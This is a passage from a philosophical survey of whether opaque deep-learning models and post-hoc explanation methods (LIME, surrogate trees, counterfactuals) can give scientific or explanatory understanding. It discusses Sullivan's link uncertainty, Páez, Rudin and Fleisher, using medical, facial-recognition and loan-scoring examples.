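Schelling asked whether segregation could arise from individual preferences alone, without institutional racism. His checkerboard model shows that it could, and we can see this without following the individual moves. Explaining why actual cities are segregated also requires evidence that such preferences influence where people move. The geographer William Clark tested this in the early 1990s, and Sullivan counts his results as limited evidence that they do. If he had found that all segregation came from institutional racism, the checkerboard would have been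 just as easy to understand but would not have explained segregation in any actual city. Justin (2024), in *Deep Learning in Science*, takes this part of Sullivan's argument to show that understanding a model is not sufficient for understanding a phenomenon.

### Three equally opaque networks

Premise 5 rests on a comparison of three networks. Researchers at Mount Sinai published the first, Deep Patient, in 2016. They trained it on the medical records of about 700,000 people and tested whether it could predict new diagnoses of 78 conditions in 76,214 of them. Sullivan reports a 15 per cent gain in accuracy. But it did poorly on uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. The researchers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so one can learn little about patients from whether they were tested. Sullivan infers that the network partly tracked doctors'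 decisions to order tests. In her view, researchers can use it to give how-possibly explanations and find correlations to investigate, but link uncertainty prevents them from using it to explain why patients fall ill.

She thinks link uncertainty is much lower for the skin-cancer classifier of Esteva and colleagues. In 2017, they took a network that had already learned to classify everyday photographs and retrained it on 129,450 images covering 2,032 skin diseases. They reported that it performed as well as 21 dermatologists on images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. The tasks included distinguishing common skin cancers from harmless growths and melanomas from ordinary moles.

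Sullivan is optimistic because doctors already had extensive evidence connecting a mole's appearance with melanoma, and relied on it when deciding which moles to biopsy. The network could therefore help them explain these decisions to patients, and might reveal new visual signs. She notes that the training images showed mostly white skin, which made the network unreliable for other people, but she regards this as a limit on its scope. It is more damaging to her example that several members of the team, writing with other colleagues in 2018, reported that one of their algorithms was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler. Dermatologists tend to measure the lesions that worry them, so rulers appeared more often beside cancers.

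Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski used the third network in a study published in 2018. They collected 35,326 photographs of white American men and women from a dating website where users stated their sexual orientation. The network, which was built for face recognition, converted each face into a list of numbers, and a simple statistical model used the numbers to distinguish gay from heterosexual people. Given one photograph of a gay man and one of a heterosexual man, the system identified which was which 81 per cent of the time. For women, the figure was 71 per cent. With five photographs of each person, accuracy rose to 91 per cent for men and 83 per cent for women. Human judges were right 61 per cent of the time for men and 54 per cent for women.

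Wang and Kosinski presented these results as support for the prenatal hormone theory, which traces sexual orientation to a fetus's exposure to androgens and predicts that gay people's faces will be less typical of their sex. Critics answered that the system could have used the way people present themselves. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov surveyed 8,000 Americans in 2018 and found that gay and heterosexual people differed in how often they wore make-up or glasses. In a 2019 replication with 20,910 new photographs, John Leuner heavily blurred the faces and still predicted orientation with 63 per cent accuracy for men and 72 per cent for women. Blurring removes most of the detail of facial shape but leaves brightness and main colours, which have no obvious connection with prenatal hormones.

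Sullivan concludes that link uncertainty in this case is vast. Wang and Kosinski acknowledged that the system used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures. Sullivan adds that they treated orientation as binary and fixed, took openly gay users of a dating site to represent all gay people, and relied on a theory that other evidence contradicts. She says the same opaque system could have helped explain sexual orientation if the other evidence had supported the theory.

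The comparison is good evidence that link uncertainty matters, but it doesn't show that opacity is harmless, because the cases compared are all similarly opaque. In the same way, growing three plants at the same temperature with different amounts of water can show that water affects growth, but not whether temperature does. Critics also undermined the facial study largely by finding out what such a system could be using, which is a way of reducing its opacity.

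### How much of the network people have to understand

Räz and Claus Beisbart argue against premise 2. A climate scientist who doesn't know how a program computes factorials still knows what a factorial is and can check the program's answers by hand. Nobody has this kind of knowledge of what a network for reading handwritten digits computes. Even with only black and white pixels, there are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible 28 by 28 pictures, and no short rule picks out the ones that look like a 7. Schelling's rule, by contrast, can be stated in one sentence. Saliency maps provide little of the missing knowledge, because each one describes how the network responds close to a single input.

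Räz and Beisbart also doubt that Deep Patient gives how-possibly explanations of disease. It shows that doctors could predict schizophrenia from medical records, but a how-possibly explanation would describe how someone could develop the disease. As Justin summarises their view, accurate predictions, how-possibly explanations and hints for further research are all necessary for explanatory understanding, but even together they are far from sufficient. Räz and Beisbart accept that a network can add to people's objectual understanding, for example by revealing correlations.

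Their main worry is that a network may predict well for the wrong reasons. They cite a medical case that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. In the 1990s, researchers had trained several systems to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and a neural network was the most accurate. Another system, which produced readable rules from the same data, learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death, because hospitals were sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. The researchers decided not to use the network on patients because nobody could check whether it had learned the same pattern.

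Sullivan could reply that this is a case of link uncertainty, since the researchers lacked evidence that asthma really protects people. Räz and Beisbart answer that the researchers would first have had to discover that the network used asthma, which is knowledge of the network. They conclude that link uncertainty and ignorance of the network cannot be separated, because reducing either usually reduces the other.

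They are less convincing about which kind of knowledge would help. They emphasise the unsolved problem of why networks generalise instead of merely memorising their training examples, and they hope for proven limits on a network's errors on new data. But such proofs usually assume that the new data come from the same source as the old. New patients from the same hospitals would have shown the same pattern, so a network that had learned it could have stayed within the proven limit. The researchers noticed the problem because they could read a rule about asthma.

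Knoks and Raleigh go further and treat ignorance of the network as part of link uncertainty. They say that Schelling labelled the parts of his model from the start, whereas nobody knows what the internal features of a network represent. They argue that until people identify these features, evidence cannot reduce link uncertainty and the network cannot explain anything about its target.

This misstates the view of Sullivan, who defines link uncertainty as a lack of evidence about the connection between model and phenomenon. She holds that her three networks are equally opaque but differ in link uncertainty. In her view, the skin-cancer classifier has little link uncertainty, although nobody had labelled its parts. Knoks and Raleigh also attribute to her the claim that only how-actually explanations bring genuine understanding, but she allows that how-possibly explanations bring understanding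 of possibilities.

As an objection, though, their point is good, and the rulers illustrate it. Medical evidence connects the look of a mole with melanoma, but it does not show that a given network responds to that look, so it cannot by itself connect the network to the disease. Sullivan's premise 2 partly allows for this, since it requires some knowledge of the features a network relies on. In a later paper, Sullivan again separates these higher-level features from the inner details of the network, which she considers much less important. Sullivan (2022) also argues, in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, that scientists need both stronger outside evidence and more transparency when mistakes would do more harm. She and her critics therefore disagree mostly about how well current methods reveal the features a network uses.

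### Beisbart's conditions for explanatory understanding

Three years after his reply with Räz, Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), looked for conditions that most theories of explanatory understanding share. On his account, a person understands why something happened if she meets five conditions:

- Explanation: she has an argument that leads to a statement of what happened. It includes something explanatory, such as a law of nature, a cause or a mechanism, and nothing irrelevant.
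- Correctness: the explanation is true, or at least fits the data in the respects that matter. It may still be highly idealized.
- Acceptance: she believes the explanation or accepts it in some weaker way.
- Ability: she can reason with it, for instance about what would have happened if the causes had been slightly different.
- Justification: she has good reasons for accepting it.

He applies these conditions to what he calls the simple setting, in which a scientist trains an ordinary network without much knowledge of the subject and uses it to make a prediction. One of his examples is a set of 32 weather networks that Weyn and colleagues built in 2021. Their forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading European weather model, although the team had used almost no meteorology to build them. Suppose such a network correctly predicts the conditions for a thunderstorm. With *h*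 for the network, its prediction amounts to this argument:

1. At noon, the weather variables had certain values.
2. The weather develops in such a way that *h* correctly converts earlier values into later ones.
3. So in the evening, the variables will have the values that *h* gives.

Both premises may be true, but neither states a known law or describes a cause or mechanism. A conventional weather simulation uses the Navier–Stokes equations in place of premise 2. These equations describe how fluids move and help explain many things besides weather. The network may have learned something just as explanatory. If so, Beisbart says that it *contains* an explanation, but the scientist cannot tell this from the success of its predictions.

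The other conditions are then hard to meet. The scientist cannot accept or justify an explanation that she cannot state. At most, she can trust that the network contains one, as Beisbart might trust that his friend Berta knows where a party is without knowing it himself. She can change the noon values and run the network again, but then she relies on the computer's reasoning, which may not rest on an explanation at all. Beisbart concludes that scientists in the simple setting typically don't understand why the predicted event occurs, although they could if they learned enough about the network.

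Beisbart considers an apparent counterexample, in which Lemos and colleagues (2023) trained a network on the observed orbits of planets and moons in the solar system and extracted Newton's law of gravitation from it. But he calls this "explanation in, explanation out", because they had built Newton's second and third laws into the network and designed some of its connections to stand for forces.

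He is more hopeful about scientists who run a model many times. Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger (2020) modeled global temperature with a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. The model reproduced the observed warming when they included the human influence on the climate but not when they left it out, which suggests that human activity is at least part of the cause. This inference works only if the model gets the relation between these quantities right and no omitted cause changes along with the altered input. When scientists have good reason to believe both, they can identify a partial cause without examining the model's inner workings. This supports Sullivan's view of opacity, though a partial cause is much less than a full explanation.

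Beisbart also points out that low link uncertainty does not guarantee an explanation, because scientists can have excellent evidence that a network tracks a real correlation and still not know why the correlation exists. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, makes this her main criticism of Sullivan. In her view, the obstacle to understanding is "mechanism uncertainty", which means not knowing which causal mechanisms produce the dependencies that a network has found. She therefore rejects the comparison with toy models such as Schelling's and compares networks to phenomenological models, which describe regularities in the data without giving the mechanism behind them, as a tide table compiled from past tides does. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, use the same comparison to argue that people can build networks with little regard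 for the theories of the field in which they use them.

Even if the skin-cancer classifier responded only to the mole, and never to a ruler, it would not show people how a skin cell becomes cancerous. Sullivan can reply that she meant a different question, such as why a doctor should biopsy a particular mole. To explain that, it is enough that moles of that kind are often cancerous, and a reliable sign is sufficient to establish this. Jensen's criticism is strongest when scientists want to know what causes the disease.

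### Networks as models of the visual system

Neuroscience is a special case because the parts of a network have natural counterparts in the brain. Buijsman and Durán explain that artificial neurons can stand for real neurons, and weights for the strength of the connections between them. The match is rough, because real neurons are far more complicated, and the brain is less neatly layered and probably doesn't learn by the algorithm engineers use to train networks.

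Much of this research concerns the ventral visual system, a series of brain areas that primates use to recognise objects. Researchers show the same images to an animal and to a network trained to classify images. They use linear regression to find a weighted sum of the network's activations that matches a neuron's firing rate, then test whether this sum also predicts the neuron's response to new images. In 2019, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo predicted responses to new images much better than traditional models of vision had.

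A good prediction of this kind doesn't show that the network and the brain work alike. The regression draws on many activations, and some may only be correlated with what the neuron responds to. In ordinary photographs, for example, a cat's shape and its fur usually appear together. An artificial unit that responds to fur could therefore help predict a neuron that responds to the shape, but it would not help with a photograph of a hairless cat.

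Sexton and Love (2022) used a more demanding test. They converted recorded brain activity into activations, fed these into a network layer and checked whether the network could still categorise the images. If the layers corresponded to successive brain areas, activity from early areas should have worked best in early layers, but it worked only in a late layer.

Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* (2025), think that much of the disagreement arises because people ask whether networks explain vision without saying what they mean. They propose five guidelines:

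1. Define "explanation". Someone who requires an accurate account of the brain's causal structure will reject models that satisfy someone who only asks for insight.
2. Specify what the model should explain. Recognising objects and seeing colours are different phenomena, and a model may explain one of them and not the other.
3. Specify which features of the model are supposed to be features of the brain. A researcher may claim this for the order of the layers but not for the training algorithm.
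4. Ask how much explanatory information the model contains, since a single model seldom explains everything about a phenomenon.
5. State what has to be intelligible, and to whom. People may fail to understand the network itself or the mapping from its activations to firing rates, and experts may come to understand what outsiders cannot.

By the third guideline, Sexton and Love's result counts against researchers who claim that the layers of a network match successive areas of the brain. It doesn't refute the philosopher Cameron Buckner, who argues that image networks show how a system can learn abstract categories, such as "chair", from examples alone. His argument concerns what a general kind of mechanism can do. It doesn't settle whether people learn categories in the same way, and some evidence points to differences. Buijsman and Durán mention that changing a few pixels in a picture of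 a panda can make a network classify it as a gibbon, a mistake no human would make.

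## Whether explanation models must be true to explain

Doctors, loan applicants and even engineers rarely learn about a network by reading its weights. They rely on explanation models, such as the linear functions that LIME produces, which only approximate the network. Philosophers disagree about whether a partly false model of a network can explain what the network does.

The doubt about whether false models can explain comes from the view that explanation is factive, which means that a falsehood can't contribute to an explanation. Eighteenth-century chemists attributed fire to phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly give off. Since phlogiston doesn't exist, most philosophers would say that these chemists never explained fire, however satisfied they were with their account.

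### The argument from factivity

Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that explanation models don't explain networks but are worth building anyway:

1. An explanation must be true, both in what it explains and in what it gives as the reason.
2. To explain an output truly, people would have to know what inside the network produced it, and with an opaque network they don't.
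3. Explanation models only approximate the network, so they are partly false.
4. Explanation models therefore don't explain the network's outputs.
5. People can understand something with the help of falsehoods.
6. Explanation models can therefore still help people understand the network.

He relies on the philosopher Catherine Elgin for premise 5. She calls idealizations "felicitous falsehoods" and requires only that they be true enough for their purpose. A subway map distorts the distances between stations, but passengers can plan a journey with it as long as it has the right lines, stations and interchanges.

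This understanding is objectual, meaning a grasp of how the network's inputs, parts and outputs depend on one another. Many philosophers accept that falsehoods can contribute to objectual understanding, but not to explanatory understanding, the grasp of why a particular thing happened. Duncan Pritchard gives the example of someone who blames vandals for a house fire that faulty wiring caused, and who plainly doesn't understand why the house burned down. Páez answers with an engineer who uses Newtonian mechanics to investigate the collapse of a bridge. Newtonian mechanics is strictly false, but it would be odd to say that she can't understand why the bridge fell. He concludes that explanatory understanding is also compatible with some falsehood, and that it is objectual understanding on a small scale. Someone who has merely heard that greenhouse gases warm the earth can't say what a huge volcanic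 eruption would do to temperatures, because that takes some knowledge of the atmosphere. He thinks understanding a single decision likewise requires some grasp of the network behind it.

The bridge example gives good reason to accept premise 5, but it also raises a problem for premise 1. If the engineer understands why the bridge fell, it is natural to say she can explain it. If she can't, then hardly any engineer has ever explained anything, and saying that LIME doesn't explain either is no great criticism. A better response is that only the central claims of an explanation have to be true. Suppose she finds that a rusted cable could no longer carry its load. That is true, and relativity doesn't change it. Even for parts of the bridge falling at 30 metres per second, relativity alters the calculated energies by only about one part in a hundred trillion.

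The same distinction weakens premise 3. In the loan example, LIME's linear model is false as a formula for all applicants, because it gave an impossible negative score to an applicant very different from the original one. But suppose someone uses it only to conclude that, for the original applicant, a small improvement in the repayment record raises the score more than an equal improvement in income. That conclusion is true of the network. So whether an explanation model misinforms people depends on what they conclude from it.

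Some methods explain the network without approximating it. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) describes formal methods that use logic to derive explanations with guarantees. One kind, called an abductive explanation, is a minimal set of facts about an input that suffices for the output. Suppose the bank lends at a score of 0.5 or more and an applicant's repayment record is 0.4. Even the highest possible income, 1, would give a score of only 0.4, so the record alone guarantees a refusal. This is exactly true of the network and seems to explain the refusal. Proving such a guarantee is easy for a product of two numbers but very hard for a large network.

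As for premise 2, Páez says many networks are random because engineers introduce chance into data selection and training. But chance in training doesn't make the finished network random. Once the weights are fixed, most networks compute the same output from the same input every time.

The bridge also differs from a network because physicists have a better theory than Newton's, which they can use to work out where his fails and by how much. Nobody has such a theory for explanation models. Engineers can run a model and the network on more inputs and compare the results, but they find the model's errors only case by case. Räz and Beisbart add, in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, that philosophers often take objectual understanding to imply some knowledge of its subject, and nobody can know a falsehood. Premise 5 is therefore safest when people know which parts of a model to disregard.

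### Approximations as scientific models

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, had already used Newtonian physics to make almost the opposite point. They note that the theory is good enough for everyday engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales. They think linear approximations and decision trees are more like such scientific models than like the explanations people give each other. An expert who knows where such a model fails can use it to find faults in a network, but it can mislead a layperson who takes it as an account of how the network works.

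To describe what the layperson is missing, they use the philosopher Mary Hesse's division of a model's properties into three groups. Positive analogies are properties that the target shares, negative analogies are properties that it lacks, and neutral analogies are properties that nobody yet knows whether it shares. In the loan example, the steeper slope for the repayment record is a positive analogy for cases close to the applicant, and the scores below zero are a negative analogy. An explanation model of a real network has many neutral analogies, and the people who receive it seldom learn which properties belong to which group.

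These limits depend partly on choices that the recipient never sees. To measure how much a patch of a photograph contributes to an output, a program has to replace the patch with something else. If it uses plain grey, grey pixels will seem to have no effect. If it uses a blurred copy, the network will appear to respond only to fine texture and ignore colour.

Mittelstadt and colleagues therefore recommend contrastive explanations, which say why one thing happened instead of another. They count counterfactuals as contrastive explanations. Counterfactuals involve no approximation but may describe a change that a loan applicant doesn't care about. Páez objects that a counterfactual isn't a contrastive explanation. Someone who asks why the bank refused the loan instead of granting it wants a fact about what happened, while a counterfactual describes something that didn't happen.

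He calls his own view of explanation models "exactly the opposite" of theirs. They object that these models resemble scientific models, but he considers the resemblance an advantage. He argues that if nobody can give a traditional explanation of an opaque network, researchers should use whatever else gives objective understanding, and that scientific models have long done so.

Páez quotes with approval Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter's demand that users know where a model is reliable and where it breaks down, but the two sides disagree about whether laypeople can be expected to know this. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter have in mind people who want to contest a decision, such as a refused loan, and may have no training in statistics. Páez hopes that designers can adapt models to such people, but he admits that there is little evidence about which models laypeople find easy to understand.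 One of the few studies he found compared tables, trees and rules, and it tested only 51 graduate business students.

### Four accounts of explanation

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, deny that traditional explanations of networks are out of reach. They take four standard accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science:

- On the deductive-nomological account, people explain an event by deducing it from laws and particular facts. A steel ball rolled across a table because magnets attract iron and someone brought a magnet close to it.
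- On the inductive-statistical account, a statistical law makes the event probable. A patient has breast cancer because she carries a mutation that raises the risk.
- On the causal-mechanical account, an explanation traces causal processes and the points where they interact, as when two sound waves meet and cancel out.
- On the new mechanist account, an explanation describes the entities and activities that regularly produce something, such as the parts of a cell that build a protein.

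They argue that none of these accounts limits complexity. A valid deduction remains valid if one of its laws is replaced with a thousand detailed laws that together imply it. The longer deduction is harder to understand but no less an explanation.

Their example is an 18-layer network that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms, a risk factor for cancer. Its developers trained it on 41,479 mammograms, and in a clinic its gradings matched those of experts 90 per cent of the time. A deductive-nomological explanation of one grading has this form:

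1. The law-like premises state the network's architecture, all its weights and the rule that it outputs the most probable grade.
2. The particular facts are the numbers that encode this mammogram.
3. Carrying out the calculation, layer by layer, gives "dense" the highest probability.
4. So the network grades the tissue as dense.

An explanation of the same form fits in a sentence for the small "exclusive or" network described earlier, but a network with the mammogram grader's design has about eleven million weights. Erasmus and colleagues accept that nobody could take in the full deduction. They use "interpretation" only for turning such an explanation into one that people can understand better.

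Páez replies in *Axe the X in XAI* that their claim is either trivial or false. If an explanation is whatever produced the output, known or unknown, then every output has one. If it is a true account that somebody can give, he thinks networks often have none.

His two reasons for the second half of this reply are not equally strong. He says that nobody can verify a network's weights, because many different settings would predict equally well. But that only means the training data don't determine the weights. The computer stores one particular setting, which anyone with the file can read. He also says that people can't connect the weights with recognisable features of the input. Erasmus and colleagues would agree, since they regard this as a failure of understanding.

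Páez's best objection is that a list of weights isn't a law. Carl Hempel, who developed the deductive-nomological account, required laws to be general and to mention no particular things. A list of weights describes one artefact, so it is like the statement that all the apples in this basket are red, which doesn't explain why any of them is red. Even here Páez isn't quite consistent. Earlier in the chapter he compares networks to laws because each covers infinitely many possible inputs.

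He deals with the other accounts more briefly. He says a network's high accuracy doesn't explain how it reached a particular output. He also says that the signals between its units are numbers, not physical processes, so talk of causes is only an analogy and the only genuine mechanism is the hardware. Researchers who look for mechanisms inside networks would dispute this last point. Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, objects that Erasmus and colleagues left out a fifth account, on which scientists explain by deriving many facts from a few patterns of argument. On that account, complexity does count against an explanation.

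Erasmus and colleagues are right that each output has a true and complete derivation, whether or not that derivation contains a law in Hempel's sense. But the derivation is just the network written out, and people want explanation models because they can't use the derivation itself. Páez prefers to speak of "understandable" rather than "explainable" AI. Will Fleisher keeps the word "explainable" and allows explanations to contain some falsehoods.

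### Toy surrogate models

In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (2024), Páez starts from toy models in science, such as Schelling's checkerboard or Boyle's law, which leave out almost everything about their targets. A toy surrogate model is equally simple but represents a whole network. He prefers such global models to local ones like LIME's because a local method can explain the same output differently after a slight change to the input or just a second round of sampling.

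A small decision tree is a typical example. To make one, a programmer runs the network on many inputs, records the outputs and trains the tree to reproduce them. The tree applies a few yes-or-no tests to an input to predict the network's output. In 2017 Bastani, Kim and Bastani extracted a tree from a random forest that classified patients' diabetes risk as high or low. The tree performed worse than the forest, but in a user study, people answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly with the tree than with a list of rules.

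Another of Páez's examples doesn't fit his definition. Jung and colleagues (2017) made a checklist for deciding which defendants to release before trial. It used only age and earlier failures to appear in court, but did as well as a random forest that used 64 features. They trained the checklist on court data, not on the forest's outputs, so it is a model of what defendants do and an alternative to the forest. It suggests that courts may not need an opaque model for this task, but it doesn't help anyone understand the forest.

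In science, a toy model and a full-scale model usually have the same target. Schelling's checkerboard and a detailed simulation of a housing market, for example, are both about cities. The target of a toy surrogate is another model, and Páez thinks this sets it apart from the two usual kinds of idealization. Physicists introduce Galilean idealizations to make a calculation manageable and hope to remove them later, but a surrogate without its simplifications would just be the network again. Aristotelian idealizations strip away everything except the factors that make a difference. Páez denies that surrogates do this, because several trees that use different features can match a network equally well.

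He infers that there is no known truth against which to judge a surrogate, and that it is a model of the network because its developer intends it as one for certain users. This goes too far, because two surrogate trees may agree with a network equally often and still make different mistakes. Anyone who can run the network can find out which tree is right about a given input, so checking is easier here than for most targets in science.

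Páez sets two conditions for objectual understanding of a network. A person must grasp which inputs matter most and how they combine to produce the output, and be able to match those inputs to things she recognises in the world. A toy surrogate can help if it approximates the network reasonably well and user tests have shown that people like her can understand it.

### A small tree for the loan network

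The bank's network multiplies income by repayment record, and the bank lends if the score is at least 0.5. A toy surrogate for it might ask two questions:

1. Is the repayment record at least 0.6? If not, predict a refusal.
2. Is income at least 0.6? If so, predict a loan. If not, predict a refusal.

If the applicants are spread evenly over all combinations of income and record, the tree predicts the bank's decision correctly for 96 per cent of them. But always predicting a refusal would be correct for 85 per cent, because the bank refuses that share of these applicants. When the tree predicts a loan, it is wrong in about 15 per cent of cases.

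| Applicant (income, record) | Network's score | Bank's decision | Tree's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.4) | 0.36 | refusal | refusal |
| (0.9, 0.6) | 0.54 | loan | loan |
| (0.6, 0.5) | 0.30 | refusal | refusal |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0.36 | refusal | loan |
| (0.95, 0.55) | 0.52 | loan | refusal |

A user can correctly infer from the tree that both inputs matter and that an excellent record won't make up for a very low income. The applicant in the first row can also correctly conclude that she would get the loan if she raised her record to 0.6. The applicant in the third row would be wrong to conclude the same, since his score would rise only to 0.36. The tree has a fixed threshold for each input, whereas in the network a higher income lowers the record an applicant needs.

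The tree checks the record first, but users also cannot infer from this that the record matters more, because a tree with the checks in the opposite order makes exactly the same predictions. The tree also doesn't show whether people with good records repay their loans.

Páez suggests that patients could use the diabetes tree to decide how to change their habits, although he acknowledges that a surrogate doesn't supply causal knowledge. The forest's inputs included the drugs that doctors had prescribed, so a patient might move into the low-risk class by giving up a prescription, but that would not make her healthier.

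He also thinks a tree gives people something they can't get by trying inputs one at a time, because each path through it covers a range of cases. That is a real advantage, but the evidence for the tree is the network's outputs for particular inputs. The tree is therefore no better supported than those trials, and it can be wrong about an output that a trial would show directly.

### Telling understanding from the feeling of it

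Someone who reads such a neat tree may well feel that she understands the bank's network. If falsehoods can contribute to understanding, we need a way to tell whether she really understands it. Páez follows the philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, who define understanding by what a person can do. On their account, she understands a network if she can work out what it would do in other circumstances, repair it, or put it to use. Researchers can test for these abilities without relying on her feeling that she understands.

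The tests that Páez reports have had mixed results. Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) found that saliency maps did very little to help people predict a network's outputs for new images. Van der Waa and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could identify the deciding factor in a system's advice and predict its advice in new situations. Counterfactuals improved neither ability. Rules helped people identify the deciding factor but not predict new advice. Páez cites this study against counterfactuals, but it also gives little support to rules, which are close to the surrogates he recommends. Many researchers don't test explanations on users; of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations, only 36 included a user study.

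Explanations can also fail for mathematical reasons. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that people who use methods such as SHAP to infer a network's behaviour may do no better than random guessing. In such a case, someone could study the explanation carefully and feel well informed, yet still know nothing about the behaviour in question.

Defining understanding by ability makes truth a requirement again, because the inferences have to be correct. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski accept this. Páez resists it because many statements about what would have happened cannot be verified. That is often so in history or economics, but people can verify such statements about a network by changing the input and running it again, so there is no need to give up truth in this case. The explanation model may be false, as long as the conclusions people draw from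 it are true of the network. By this standard, the applicant who correctly expected a loan at a record of 0.6 understood something about the bank's network, and the one who wrongly expected it only thought he did, although both had read the tree correctly. A questionnaire that marks answers against the tree would not detect this difference.

Success in familiar cases is not enough either. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, describe how the British navy began to give all its sailors lemons against scurvy in 1797. The remedy usually worked, but for more than a century nobody knew why it sometimes failed. The discovery of vitamin C explained the failures, which had occurred, for instance, when people boiled the juice to preserve it. Boge and Mosig conclude that the results of explanation methods should be as testable as other scientific explanations. A good test of a surrogate includes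 inputs on which it is likely to fail. Testing the loan tree only on applicants who were very strong or very weak on both inputs would reveal no mistakes, because all its mistakes concern applicants with scores between 0.36 and 0.6. These applicants are close to the bank's limit and have the most reason to ask for an explanation.

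## Explanation methods as idealized models of a network

Tests can show that people draw wrong conclusions from a particular explanation model. Some critics object more generally that an explanation model is a separate system, built after the event, that produces similar outputs in a different way. On this view, the explanation is like a sensible motive made up by someone who has forgotten why he did something.

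### The rationalization objection

By 2021, lawmakers were moving towards requiring explanations for the outputs of medical AI. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, published that July, Babic, Gerke and colleagues argued that such a rule would do little good, because the reasons an explanation model produces need not be the actual reasons for the diagnosis, or even be causally connected to them. They called the apparent benefit "fool's gold" and the result "ersatz understanding", since doctors would believe they understood the network better when they did not.

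They made an exception for researchers, who can build many different approximations of a network and use them to generate hypotheses to test. Boge and Mosig likewise hold that scientists can gain genuine understanding from explanation methods if they embed the results suitably in their research. Doctors can seldom do that while treating a patient.

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong". If an explanation model matched the network completely, people could use it instead of the network, so any explanation model they still need must be inaccurate somewhere. If it agrees with the network in 90 per cent of cases, Rudin says, a tenth of its explanations are incorrect, and users can't trust any of them because they can't tell which ones are wrong.

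The last step does not follow, because the 90 per cent measures how often the outputs agree, not whether the explanation gives the right reasons for them. LIME's model of the loan network gave an absurd score for a distant applicant but correctly described what mattered for the applicant it was built for. A model can also match most of a network's outputs and give the wrong reasons for them, as Rudin's best example shows. In it, a hypothetical network predicts whether released prisoners will be arrested again, using their age and criminal history but not their race. In the data she has worked with, race is correlated with both. An explanation model could therefore be fairly accurate if it used the rule that the network predicts arrest for people who are black. It would reproduce most of the outputs but badly misinform a defendant about the reason for his own.

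Rudin thinks journalists at ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to assess defendants. The journalists fitted a linear model that included race to the program's scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls the critics' complaint the rationalization objection and gives it this form:

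1. Explanation models do not compute the same function as the network.
2. They match the network imperfectly.
3. An explanation model with both of these faults probably doesn't give a significant degree of understanding.
4. Explanation models therefore don't give a significant degree of understanding.

By "significant" he means enough for what people use explanation methods to do. This conclusion is weaker than the claim that the understanding is ersatz, so the objection is easier to defend.

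Fleisher describes the fault in premise 1 as a difference in algorithm as well as in function. The difference in algorithm separates it from premise 2, because two programs can agree on every output while working differently. For instance, one might multiply by repeated addition and another by looking up the answer in a table. Rudin's rule about race comes close to this, since it reaches mostly right outputs in the wrong way. If premise 1 were only about functions, the two premises would look like the same point, because any mismatch in outputs is already a difference in function if a function is just a pairing of inputs with outputs.

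*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* answers Rudin by pointing out that the simple, readable models she wants people to use instead of explanation models are also imperfect simplifications of the world, and nobody rejects them for that. But this misses her complaint. A readable model that decides who gets bail may be wrong about who will be arrested, yet anyone can see exactly why it gave the output it did. In the notation used so far, Rudin is worried that *g* may not match *h*, and this problem doesn't arise when *h* is readable, because then no *g* is needed.

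Fleisher has a better answer. He accepts premises 1 and 2 and rejects premise 3, because many successful scientific models have both faults.

### Understanding as a grasp of causal patterns

Fleisher's answer depends on what he means by understanding. Páez thought explanation models give people objectual understanding of a network. Fleisher is concerned with explanatory understanding, such as an applicant's understanding of why the bank refused her a loan. On his definition, a person understands why something happened if she grasps an explanation of it, which consists of information about the relevant causal patterns. To grasp the explanation, she has to accept it and be able to use and manipulate the information. Fleisher considers this sufficient for understanding and leaves open whether there are other ways to understand something.

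A causal pattern, as the philosopher Angela Potochnik uses the term, is a regularity in what happens when someone changes one thing and leaves everything else alone. It may hold only within limits and have exceptions. In the loan network, raising the repayment record raises the score. An applicant who accepts this, and can work out that a better record would have helped her, understands to some degree why her score was low, even if she doesn't know that the network multiplies two numbers. Someone who does know that understands the score better, just as a climate scientist understands the increase in wildfires better than a layperson who has only heard about heat and drought.

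The definition allows false models because people have to grasp the pattern, and a model can convey a pattern correctly while misdescribing what produces it. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) similarly argues that explanations can improve clinicians' "functional understanding" of a system, and the accuracy of the decisions they make with it, without replicating its exact reasoning.

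Fleisher still treats truth as a requirement. If a bank tells an applicant it refused her because of her income when something else drove the decision, it hasn't given her the explanation Fleisher thinks it owes her.

### Simplification in the ideal gas law

Fleisher treats three benefits as signs that a misrepresentation is an idealization rather than a mere distortion. An idealization can simplify the model, indicate what makes no difference, or focus attention on one causal pattern. He looks for each benefit in scientific models and then in LIME.

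The ideal gas law is a standard example of simplification. It relates the pressure P of a gas to its volume V, its temperature T and the amount of gas n, with a constant R:

P = nRT/V

The model behind the law treats molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract one another. The van der Waals equation corrects both falsehoods:

P = nRT/(V − nb) − an²/V²

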